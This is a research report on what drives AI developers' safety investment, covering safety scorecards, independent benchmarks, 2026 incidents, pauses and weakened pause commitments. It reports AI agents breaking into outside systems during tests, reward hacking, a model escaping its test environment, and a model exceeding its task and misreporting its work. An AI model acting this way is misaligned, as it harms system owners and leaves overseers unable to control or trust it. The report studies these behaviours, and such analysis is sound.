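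The scoring also helped some of these companies on four indicators about marking AI-made sound and images so that people can recognise them. Eight companies that made no models for generating sound or images received all four points anyway, as many as Apple earned in total. Apple does make such models but earned none of these four points.

### Large companies and start-ups

Resources do not appear to be the main reason companies invest in safety, because scores varied much more within each group of companies than between group averages. The six signatories that were the most valuable listed technology companies in the United States at the end of 2024 (Apple, Nvidia, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon and Meta) averaged 57.8%. The six start-ups (OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Inflection, Scale AI and Stability AI) averaged 52.8%, and the four other listed companies 47.5%. Scores ranged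 from 13.3% to 76.7% among the six most valuable companies and from 36.7% to 83.3% among the start-ups.

This comparison depends heavily on Apple. Without it, the giants average 66.7% and size looks more important. Apple had five months after signing to publish evidence, while every other company had at least 15. But even a full score for marking sound and images would have raised Apple's score only to 26.7%, still the lowest. Apple is worth more than $3 trillion and could clearly afford to publish more about its precautions, so having the money doesn't ensure that a company will do so.

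The top six developers vary in size, but all have a close connection to the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were building such models, while Microsoft and Amazon had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and Anthropic respectively. The four lower-scoring start-ups were further from the frontier.

Under the decision rule, this might matter for two reasons. More capable models can do more harm, which raises L, and officials watch their developers more closely, which raises B. The commitments were to last until regulations covering the same issues came into force, so the leading developers also had the most to gain from showing that voluntary action could work. The large polluters that joined 33/50 were in a similar position. But a rubric about advanced models will also favour the companies that make them, even if the others are equally careful.

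### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers a different set of companies, including Chinese and European ones. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. For the latest edition (summer 2026), it gathered evidence on nine companies from public documents and a survey of the companies, with a cutoff of 3 June 2026. It organised the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance.

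Seven outside experts then gave letter grades. The institute converted each grade to a number, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and then across the six domains. The table shows the results and some features of each company. Size is approximate and covers the whole group a developer belongs to. "Small" means around a thousand employees or fewer, and "very large" means more than 50,000.

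| Developer | Grade (score) | Founded | Size | Ownership and control | Models | Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 2021 | Large | Public benefit corporation | Closed | US |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 2015 | Large | Public benefit corporation controlled by a foundation | Mostly closed | US |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | 2010 | Very large | Subsidiary of Alphabet | Mostly closed | UK and US |
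| Meta | D+ (1.32) | 2004 | Very large | Listed, controlled by its founder | Mixed | US |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | 2019 | Small | Listed | Mostly open | China |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | 2009 | Very large | Subsidiary of Alibaba | Mixed | China |
| xAI | F (0.65) | 2023 | Large | Part of SpaceX, controlled by its founder | Mostly closed | US |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | 2023 | Small | Controlled by its founder | Open | China |
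| Mistral | F (0.33) | 2023 | Small | Founders and outside investors | Mostly open | France |

The four companies that appear in both sets of scores finish in the same order, except that Anthropic and OpenAI swap places. But both sets are based mainly on what companies publish, so neither independently confirms the other.

### Ownership and control

The two highest-scoring companies are public benefit corporations, whose directors must legally balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. This fits the idea that owners who care about more than money will spend more on safety. However, the index partly creates this link, because one of its indicators is whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit.

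That indicator belongs to the governance domain, which makes up a sixth of the overall score. Averaging the letter grades in the other five domains gives about 2.5 for Anthropic, 2.1 for OpenAI, 2.0 for Google DeepMind and 1.0 for Meta. The four companies stay in the same order, so their governance grades don't account for the ranking.

The legal form may still have little effect. Inflection is also a public benefit corporation, but met only 11 of the 30 White House indicators. Founders who were already worried about AI might choose this form, and would take precautions under any other form too. Anthropic said in the institute's survey that it began as a safety research lab.

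A founder who controls a company could make it either more or less cautious. The founder can turn down a profitable but dangerous product without fear of being fired, but nobody inside the company can easily stop the founder from releasing it. The three companies the table lists as founder-controlled received a D+ and two Fs. Google DeepMind got a C, but it is not a clear contrast because Alphabet's two founders together hold a majority of Alphabet's shareholder votes.

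Having a large parent company that could pay for safety work doesn't guarantee a good grade either. Google DeepMind (C), Alibaba Cloud (D-) and xAI (F) all have one.

### Age, country and open models

The three companies with failing grades were all founded in 2023. An organisation's age also predicted its preparedness in Sadiq's employee survey. AI developers may need several years to write policies and build a testing team. But Anthropic is younger than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud and scored about three times as high as they did.

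The scores also differ between developers of open and closed models. Anyone can download and modify an open model, but customers can use a closed one only through the developer's service. The top three companies mainly sell access to closed models. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* notes that the three Chinese developers and Mistral release open models, and that all four finished in the lower half of the ranking.

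The table cannot show whether their openness, their country or something else accounts for this. None of the four is American, and three are small. A Chinese developer with mostly closed models, or a small American one with open models, would help separate these explanations, but the index has neither. Nine companies are also too few for a regression with this many features.

Like the leaders, xAI is based in the United States, keeps its best models mostly closed and has plenty of money, but its grade was an F, so these features are not enough to ensure a good grade. The reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. Like Apple, xAI had the means to do more.

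### Published safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. The institute graded these policies as one of its six domains, using indicators that the research nonprofit SaferAI had developed for its own ratings. The reviewers considered how each company identifies risks, what results would trigger a response, which safeguards would follow, and who has the authority to enforce them.

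Five of the nine companies had published a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The reviewers judged Anthropic's the most detailed, with defined risk levels, a named officer responsible for the policy and some outside review. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its internal safety advisory group. The reviewers could not tell who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the agreement of senior executives. Meta's framework gives the board no power over releases. One reviewer called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because its framework doesn't specify who makes the decision.

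These details matter because a company gives up almost nothing by writing down a threshold until it has to delay a product to comply. A framework that lets executives set its limits aside could easily be symbolic adoption. Few of the frameworks state in numbers what test result would trigger a stronger safeguard, so outsiders often couldn't tell whether a company had broken its own rule.

The grades for frameworks differ from those for current harms, the domain that depends most on how a company's products behave.

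| Developer | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- |
| Meta | C- | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | C- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- | D |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | D- |

The top three companies lead on both frameworks and harms. Among the rest, a better framework grade is not associated with a better harms grade. Meta's grade is three steps higher than those of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud on frameworks (C- against D-) but three steps lower on harms. xAI also has a better framework grade than the two Chinese companies, but it failed on harms after reports that its Grok chatbot had produced sexual images of children on a large scale.

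The grades for harms combine test results with a record of serious incidents. A company with billions of users will have more incidents than one with few, even if each conversation is equally safe, so part of Meta's low grade may reflect the number of people who use its products.

### Points for disclosure

A company can score badly on either scale because it does little on safety or because it publishes little about what it does. The Future of Life Institute says it often cannot tell which is the case, and it has to assume that companies' official statements are true. Wang and colleagues gave no points where they found no public evidence, although only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything.

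All 16 signatories earned the point for reporting what their models can do, but this is also good advertising, which any company would want customers to see. Wang and colleagues also chose to credit helpful steps even where a company did something that worked against them. Meta, for example, earned a point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

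The indicator closest to actual investment was whether a company gives its trust and safety team adequate resources or real authority. Only Google and Inflection passed, although Inflection had one of the lowest total scores. OpenAI failed despite having the highest total. The total score is therefore a poor guide to which companies had shown that they support their safety staff.

Developers may keep the details of how they protect their model weights secret as a precaution, since those details could help someone steal the weights. But Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI published enough to get two of the three points on weight security, so some disclosure seems possible without much danger.

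Another problem is that the scores partly depend on whether a company answered the institute's survey. The five companies that answered (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai) all rank above the four that did not (Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral). Answering is one of ten indicators in the information-sharing domain. If reviewers weighted those ten equally, it would be worth at most about 0.07 points overall (4.3 ÷ 10 ÷ 6). That could reverse the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are 0.01 apart, but it could not move a failing company into the top three.

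Not answering the survey could lower a developer's score further if it left the reviewers with less to read. Earlier results suggest that this effect is modest. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek did not answer its survey in summer 2025, but its *AI Safety Index* (2025) still placed Anthropic first. The next table compares that edition with the summer 2026 edition.

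| Response to the two surveys | Companies | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Answered only in 2026 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta | +0.18 |
| Answered both | OpenAI, Z.ai | +0.22 |
| Answered neither | DeepSeek | +0.10 |
| Answered only in 2025 | xAI | −0.58 |

The companies that began answering gained no more than those that had always answered. xAI's fall was much larger than the other companies' changes, but it followed the reports about Grok, so not answering is unlikely to be the whole cause. The institute also changed some of its indicators between the two editions.

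Answering the institute's questions can even hurt a company. OpenAI told the institute that outside experts finished testing its model only after staff across the company had started using it. The reviewers criticised this, and the institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks earlier. The reviewers could not make the same criticism of a company that had not said when it tests.

### Business models and legal duties

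Mistral told the news agency AFP that the institute's framework doesn't suit its way of developing models, NDTV reports. This objection has some merit. One indicator measures whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples). A company that sells access to a closed model can monitor or refuse such training, but once a company has published a model's weights, it can't control what people do with them.

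But if users can remove the safeguards from an open model, the low grade also reflects a real hazard that the developer has chosen to create. Developers can still test how much harm a modified version of an open model could do before they release it. Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned them for dangerous biological and cyber tasks. It skipped this test for the closed model GPT-5.5 because customers would not have its weights.

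Two of the index's other indicators have little to do with precautions. One is whether a company endorsed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists agree that it can be made safe, and the other concerns military work. A developer that takes great care with its models could still disagree with the institute on either subject.

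Some of the safety work that earns good grades is not voluntary. The institute says that the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than leadership by the companies. It also says that American and European developers published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, including some under California's frontier AI law. The White House scores cover an earlier period with fewer legal duties, so they better measure what companies did by choice, but they are more out of date.

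### Independent tests

Researchers can test models themselves instead of relying on what developers disclose. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, runs a tracker with 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which is based on a TechCrunch report, describes the first results. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model finds a loophole that earns a good score without doing the task. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates, down to 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The rate was 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

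Google's models did far better at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time, the lowest rate of any model. Anthropic's models were close behind, while attackers succeeded against an open model from Nvidia 94.3% of the time. Open models were generally easier to manipulate.

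These results give some support to the high grades for OpenAI and Anthropic and the low grade for xAI. Google's models came first on one danger and did very badly on another, so a single score for a company can mislead. Part of the difference may be because the two results are for different models.

Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls what it publishes. It has developed benchmarks with Nvidia, but Nvidia's model still ranked last on prompt injection.

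A model's good behaviour doesn't prove that its developer spent money on safety for its own sake. A model that cheats on programming tasks is a worse product, so even a developer that cared only about sales would want to fix it. Reducing such reward hacking may therefore be an ordinary investment that also improves safety. Protection against biological misuse would be a better test of voluntary investment, because few paying customers need it. The tracker found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure.

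Such tests are becoming more important because developers are publishing less. The *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, notes that independent tests don't always confirm what developers report. Scores based on disclosure will still rank companies correctly if the most secretive are also the least careful, but they will become less useful if careful companies become secretive too, for example to protect trade secrets.

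### Staff and money

Neither set of scores measures how much a developer spends on safety. The Future of Life Institute's survey asked how many full-time technical staff work in teams that focus mainly on safety research. Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", and it said they work on the immediate safety of its products, such as filters and protection against users who try to bypass them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but did not say how large they are.

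Even complete answers would be hard to compare. A developer with 100 safety researchers among 1,000 employees devotes 10% of its staff to safety, while one with 200 among 5,000 devotes 4% but may learn more about a danger that both face. Job titles are also an unreliable guide to who works on safety, because someone who trains a model to follow instructions more closely may be making it safer, more useful or both.

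Z.ai also reported five kinds of emergency preparation, including a live drill in the past year, a 24-hour duty roster and a tested method of withdrawing a model within 12 hours. In the terms used for earthquakes, this is preparedness rather than mitigation. The company still failed the risk-assessment domain, which concerns testing before release. The institute cannot verify survey answers, so they don't establish whether the drill was a serious exercise.

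OpenAI reported the only large sum. Its controlling foundation has initially committed $25 billion to health and what it calls AI resilience, and in March 2026 promised to invest at least $1 billion of this within a year. Resilience includes independent testing, industry standards and safety research, but in its answer OpenAI does not say how the money is split between resilience and health. The foundation's grants are separate from whatever OpenAI spends on making its own models safe. A $2 million programme for outside research on AI and mental health drew more than 1,000 applications.

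The institute did not ask in its survey about safety budgets or the share of computing power that goes to safety research. That share matters because safety researchers need the same scarce chips that a developer could use to train its next model or serve customers. The institute also leaves out spending on securing model weights, because companies rarely disclose it.

For some developers, forgone revenue may be a larger cost of safety than salaries or chips. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. In April 2026 it released its Mythos model to only a few trusted organisations because the model was so good at finding software weaknesses. Wider sales would presumably have brought in more money at first, but a serious attack using Mythos could have cost the company far more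 than the revenue it gave up.

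## What has moved AI developers to do more or less?

A company's grade shows how it compares with its competitors, but not what made it more or less careful than before. Following the same companies over time helps, because a developer's home country and legal form rarely change, so they can't explain a change in its behaviour. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their work for safety reasons, although both had already weakened their promises to pause. Over the same period their models were involved in serious incidents, they faced pressure from competitors, and governments were introducing new rules.

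### The 2026 incidents and pauses

An AI agent is a model that carries out long tasks by running code and using other software. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into outside computer systems without permission. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three similar incidents in which its Claude models had entered real systems during tests that should have been offline.

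The table shows what the companies held back at their own expense. Anthropic took two of the listed steps before it knew about its incidents. The table draws mainly on OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A training environment is a set of tasks on which a model practises and earns rewards for success.

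| Date in 2026 | What the company held back | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos model, which had started to cheat on tasks | Training resumed from an earlier point |
| April | Anthropic froze its training environments for about a month, moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features | Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer |
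| After the July incident | OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back larger runs for longer | A large run restarted on 28 August; some smaller ones were still on hold on 1 September |
| August | OpenAI delayed its model GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI released it in September and limited its most advanced hacking skills to a small group of testers |
| August | Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and paused riskier training for several weeks | By 31 August the tests and most training had resumed; some high-risk environments were still on hold |
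| By 25 September | OpenAI halted work with its most powerful models after another agent got online | OpenAI planned to take further precautions first |
| 28 September | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI went back to work on safety and alignment |

Reports differ on how much OpenAI stopped in September. According to Mint, it halted training, evaluations and any use of its most powerful models with tools. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* describes a narrower halt, to training on tasks that involve external tools. OpenAI doesn't seem to have abandoned the Astra series, since Gray Swan's tracker includes results for GPT-6.2 Astra.

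Neither company put a figure on what the summer's measures cost. If Anthropic's 150 engineers each cost $400,000 a year and spent three months on the work, their pay would come to $15 million. Delayed products may well have cost more. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI accepted that its limits on Astra would stop some customers from doing legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

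But the pauses were partial. OpenAI continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company also reviewed individual workloads and let some restart, while a significant number waited for more secure systems.

It is also unclear how much safer the released model was. OpenAI built a simulated test in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model involved in the Hugging Face incident, tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. However, in simulations run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers. The two tests gave the models different opportunities to misbehave, so both results may be right.

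### What else could explain the pauses?

Anthropic dates its transfer of 150 engineers to the spring, before it knew of the July incidents, although ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents the transfer as a new measure. In early April, Anthropic's security team concluded that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and that the company's own use of agents had outgrown its controls. The earliest of the three break-ins also happened in April, but Anthropic didn't discover it for about three months, so it can't have prompted the transfer.

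The August pauses are easier to connect with the incidents. Anthropic says it began its investigation because OpenAI had disclosed a break-in. According to a letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar, the investigation began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic therefore reacted to a competitor's accident before it knew about its own, and much faster than most of the coal mines described earlier.

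This makes the effect of an incident harder to measure. If developers without an incident also become more careful after reading about a competitor's, comparing the two groups will understate the effect. Without a comparison group, however, anything else that changed that summer would be counted as an effect of the incident.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two separate reasons for slowing down. One was the Hugging Face incident. The other was early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's frontier safety framework. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help.

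OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) had announced on 7 August that the company could not rule this out. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident, and the framework calls for stronger safeguards while a Critical model is still in development. OpenAI might therefore have delayed Astra even without the incident. If so, its written policy affected a costly decision, which would be evidence that the policy was not adopted purely as a symbol.

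OpenAI also had reason to worry about the government. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release in June, citing national security, and similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol. Members of Congress were also promoting an AI Kill Switch Act, according to an article on Rep. Lieu's office website. A White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of Astra's delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

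A company that fears a government suspension can save money by delaying its own release. Suppose a delay for better safeguards costs $40 million in lost sales but lowers the chance of a suspension from 30% to 5%. If a suspension would cost $200 million, the delay saves an expected $50 million (25% of $200 million), which is more than it costs, even if the safeguards never prevent an accident.

The September decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra has a commercial explanation too. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It sometimes went beyond its assigned task and did not always tell users accurately what it had done. Like reward hacking, both faults would also make the model a worse product.

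The timing may also have mattered. OpenAI shelved the model a day before its annual developer conference, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly supported a slower pace of development that same month. Releasing a model that had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations would have been embarrassing then.

Staff may have influenced both companies, but the evidence is clearer for Anthropic. By the end of August, many of its employees and some of its senior leaders had signed a letter calling for greater coordination on the pace of AI development. A company that ignores such a letter risks losing researchers who are hard to replace. But since leaders signed too, the letter may reflect views that managers and staff already shared.

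Some managers may have learned that the danger was greater than they had thought. Anthropic tested one possible cause of its incidents by training a model in 80 environments where cheating could earn rewards. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. None of the publicly available Claude models that Anthropic ran through the same simulations behaved as badly. This result should raise managers' estimate of Δp, the decision rule's term for the reduction in risk from fixing the environments.

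The experiment can't explain the April freeze, which Anthropic attributes to problems it had already seen. Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could check them, and during the freeze it found faults in more than 10% of those in use. Fixing them probably made the models more useful as well as safer. In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had not led it to expect such serious misbehaviour. That would also be a reason to revise its view of the risk.

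OpenAI also changed the internal testing that the Future of Life Institute had criticised. For Astra, OpenAI introduced an evaluation that a model must pass before internal use. The institute's criticism, the Hugging Face incident and Astra's new capabilities could each have led to this change.

### Weaker promises to pause

Both companies reduced their written commitments while pausing more in practice. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, its frontier safety framework, in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

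Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from a more ambitious set of measures for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally".

Its main argument is that a careful developer might make the world less safe by pausing while others continue. Developers with weaker safeguards would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Whether this is true depends partly on what the paused developer's customers do.

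Suppose a careful developer and a careless one each serve half the market. If either served the whole market, the yearly chance of a disaster would be 1% with the careful developer and 3% with the careless one. With the market split evenly, the risk is 2%. If the careful developer pauses and all its customers switch, the risk rises to 3%. But if only a fifth of them switch and the rest wait, the careless developer serves 60% of the old market and the risk falls to 1.8%. In this example, a unilateral pause reduces the risk if fewer than a third of the customers switch.

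The calculation also assumes that the developer knows it is the more careful of the two. Every developer has an interest in believing this, and a developer that is wrong would be using the argument to justify making the world more dangerous. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons less related to competition. It said it had found it hard to tell when a model crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests alone didn't prove that the risk was high. It also cited an "anti-regulatory political climate" and safeguards that no company could achieve alone. RAND, a research organisation, had described its own strictest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

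Another explanation is that Anthropic's promise to pause became harder to keep. It was easy to keep in 2023, when, as the company recalls, language models were essentially chat interfaces. By 2026 its models were closer to the thresholds, so the same promise could have forced it to stop. A company might drop such a promise for this reason even if its competitors were making no progress.

At least one other developer retreated before Anthropic did. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that four leading developers had weakened or abandoned their promises to pause.

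| Developer | Framework the reviewers examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It can adjust its safeguards in response to competitors' models |
| Anthropic | April 2026, an update of version 3.0 | It will consider a pause, depending on what competitors do |
| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | It has in effect dropped the pause commitments in earlier versions |
| Meta | April 2026 | It has weakened its pause commitments |

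OpenAI allows itself such adjustments only if it announces them publicly, the overall risk of severe harm does not rise, and its safeguards remain more protective than those of other developers. When a comparison with competitors plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic requires approval from its board and from a separate trust that oversees the company. These conditions make the policies stricter than a promise to match competitors.

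One reviewer said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But OpenAI had published its version ten months earlier, so Anthropic can't have caused that change. The other developers might have copied one another, or they might all have reacted to more capable models and the same political climate. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Still, readers can check the main changes in the companies' own policies.

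People also disagree about whether Anthropic broke its original promise or used an exception it had always had. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. A reader commenting on a copy of the post on the LessWrong forum replies that "if needed", the wording of an earlier promise to delay development, would be a strange way to describe a delay that depended on competitors.

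No developer will pause first if each will pause only when the others do. The Future of Life Institute describes this problem in statements that Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind made in mid-2026. All three expressed support for the option of a pause, but they made pausing conditional on several well-resourced companies, including American and Chinese ones, stopping at the same time on terms that outsiders could verify. None defined what would start or end a pause.

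Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace again in September, and Altman agreed. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed on its own to only one of Amodei's proposals, letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. This access could make a later agreement easier to verify, but it doesn't require either company to slow down.

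Competition can also lead companies to do more. Within a few months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar ones, which Anthropic presents as a successful "race to the top". But governments were also asking for such policies. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* notes that companies promised in May 2024 to write them. Google DeepMind and OpenAI might have written theirs anyway.

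The new version of Anthropic's policy also added a requirement that the company publish regular reports on the risks of its models. In August it disclosed in one of them that filters against biological-weapons misuse had not been running on some of its contractors' chats. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. The stricter promise to pause was still in force for most of that time, but it had not ensured that an existing safeguard worked.

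### What the law now requires

Some measures that developers used to take voluntarily are becoming legal duties. The Future of Life Institute quotes from California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which all require large developers to publish and follow a frontier safety framework. WXXI News reports that New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so companies that follow it before then do so voluntarily. In the table, a dash means that the institute cites no such rule for that state.

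| Duty of a large developer | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explain how it reviews safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protect staff who report serious dangers, and give them an anonymous way to do so | Yes | – | Yes |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | – | – | Yes |

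The companies still decide much of what their frameworks contain, so making them legally bound by their published promises could lead them to leave out any they are unsure they can keep. Some developers may have weakened their promises to pause for this reason rather than because of competition. Anthropic partly avoids the problem by publishing its legal commitments in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and describing its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

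These laws could also change how we classify OpenAI's delay of Astra. If OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to comply with California's law, it had a legal duty to follow the framework's rule on Critical models. The delay would then be partly compliance, even though OpenAI wrote the rule.

The wording of Meta's framework suggests a legal motive. In the April 2026 version, Meta promises staff a way to report any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk. The same phrase appears in whistleblower rules in California and Illinois. Meta also promises its head of risk enough "human, financial, and computational resources", which is almost the wording of the European Union's code of practice. Meta very likely wrote these passages with the new rules in mind, though it could still mean what it wrote.

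A legal requirement for an annual audit would add the most at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, because the institute found no audit in their frameworks. Anthropic has already promised an outside review roughly once a year, though only of whether it followed its main procedures. OpenAI's framework includes independent audits of security.

Companies that make general-purpose models also have legal duties under the European Union's AI Act, but they can choose whether to sign its code of practice. Those that sign agree to base release decisions on whether the risks are acceptable, and to make specific people responsible for managing those risks. Signing the White House accord of September 2026 was also voluntary.

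Developers have signed such pledges before without doing much of what they promised. Mistral signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit. Signatories should set risk thresholds and commit not to develop or release a model if they can't keep its risks below them. When the institute assessed Mistral two years later, the company had not published a safety framework. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had also signed a set of Chinese commitments without publishing frameworks.

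The companies' earlier promises to the White House had a similar problem. A year after the first companies signed in July 2023, Transformer found that the companies were technically keeping most of the promises, but often weakly. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although the commitments mentioned this ability. Meta replied that it tested whether its models could hack independently, which could be a precursor to copying themselves. The companies had also agreed to reward outsiders who reported problems. OpenAI's scheme excluded problems with its models, while Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded "jailbreaks", which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracked the companies, said the wording was so vague that even a scheme with many exclusions arguably complied.

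## Which findings carry over to AI developers?

Most of the evidence on voluntary safety investment comes from organisations that mine coal, make chemicals or run shops. A finding about them applies to AI developers only if three conditions hold. Whatever causes the pattern has to operate in AI companies too. The organisational feature linked to safety investment has to mean the same thing in both places. The AI companies also have to fall within the range that the researchers studied, because a pattern among small firms may stop or reverse among giant ones.

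The link between size and precautions in Memphis meets only one of these conditions. If large organisations prepare more because a consultant's fee costs them less per employee, the same should be true of any business that hires consultants. But the number of employees is a poor measure of how much money or computing power an AI developer controls. The survey also reached too few large organisations to support strong conclusions about companies with tens of thousands of employees.

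A finding that fails a condition can still be useful. Limited liability, reputation and the wish to prevent a new law don't depend on what a company makes. For example, a court can't collect more than a company owns, whether it sells solvents or language models. The direction of an effect may therefore carry over even when its size doesn't. The 85% fall in repeat accidents, for instance, is specific to coal mines.

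### The debate over industrial analogies

Researchers already draw lessons for AI from older industries, most often nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that make this comparison. Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the research, and people disagree about how dangerous it is.

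Hatz replies that an analogy can help even when the two cases differ. It can supply concepts, make ambitious proposals easier to discuss, or show what won't work. For example, Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, and concluded that AI developers can't put off safety work until just before they build a powerful system, because rivals would be close behind. But this defence doesn't help much when we want to predict which developers will invest in safety. We can expect large AI developers to be careful because large chemical companies were only if the two industries are alike in the relevant way. Hatz also left out works that made no recommendations for AI, so her sample probably favours authors who found the comparison useful.

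*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear power the most direct parallel to AI among the industries it examines, and compares a reactor meltdown with AI that escapes human control. Since 1957, American law has capped what the nuclear industry pays for an accident at the maximum insurance available to it. Nuclear operators therefore bear only part of a very large loss, as AI developers would, so they are a better comparison than the businesses in Memphis.

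Drug trials and aviation offer models of outside checking. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) draws on both but concedes that the analogies are imperfect. AI changes so quickly that what an audit before release must assess keeps changing, and experts agree less about what to measure in AI than about how to judge whether an aircraft is fit to fly. This is a problem for the second condition, because passing an inspection means less when nobody has settled what the inspector should look for.

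In these industries, strict oversight often came only after a disaster. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), American drug companies did not need approval to sell a product until after a medicine called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. Aviation was partly an exception. Industry leaders championed the federal law of 1926 because they thought aeroplanes would not reach their commercial potential without safety standards. But it was a crash over the Grand Canyon in 1956 that led to much stricter standards.

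### Customers and strangers

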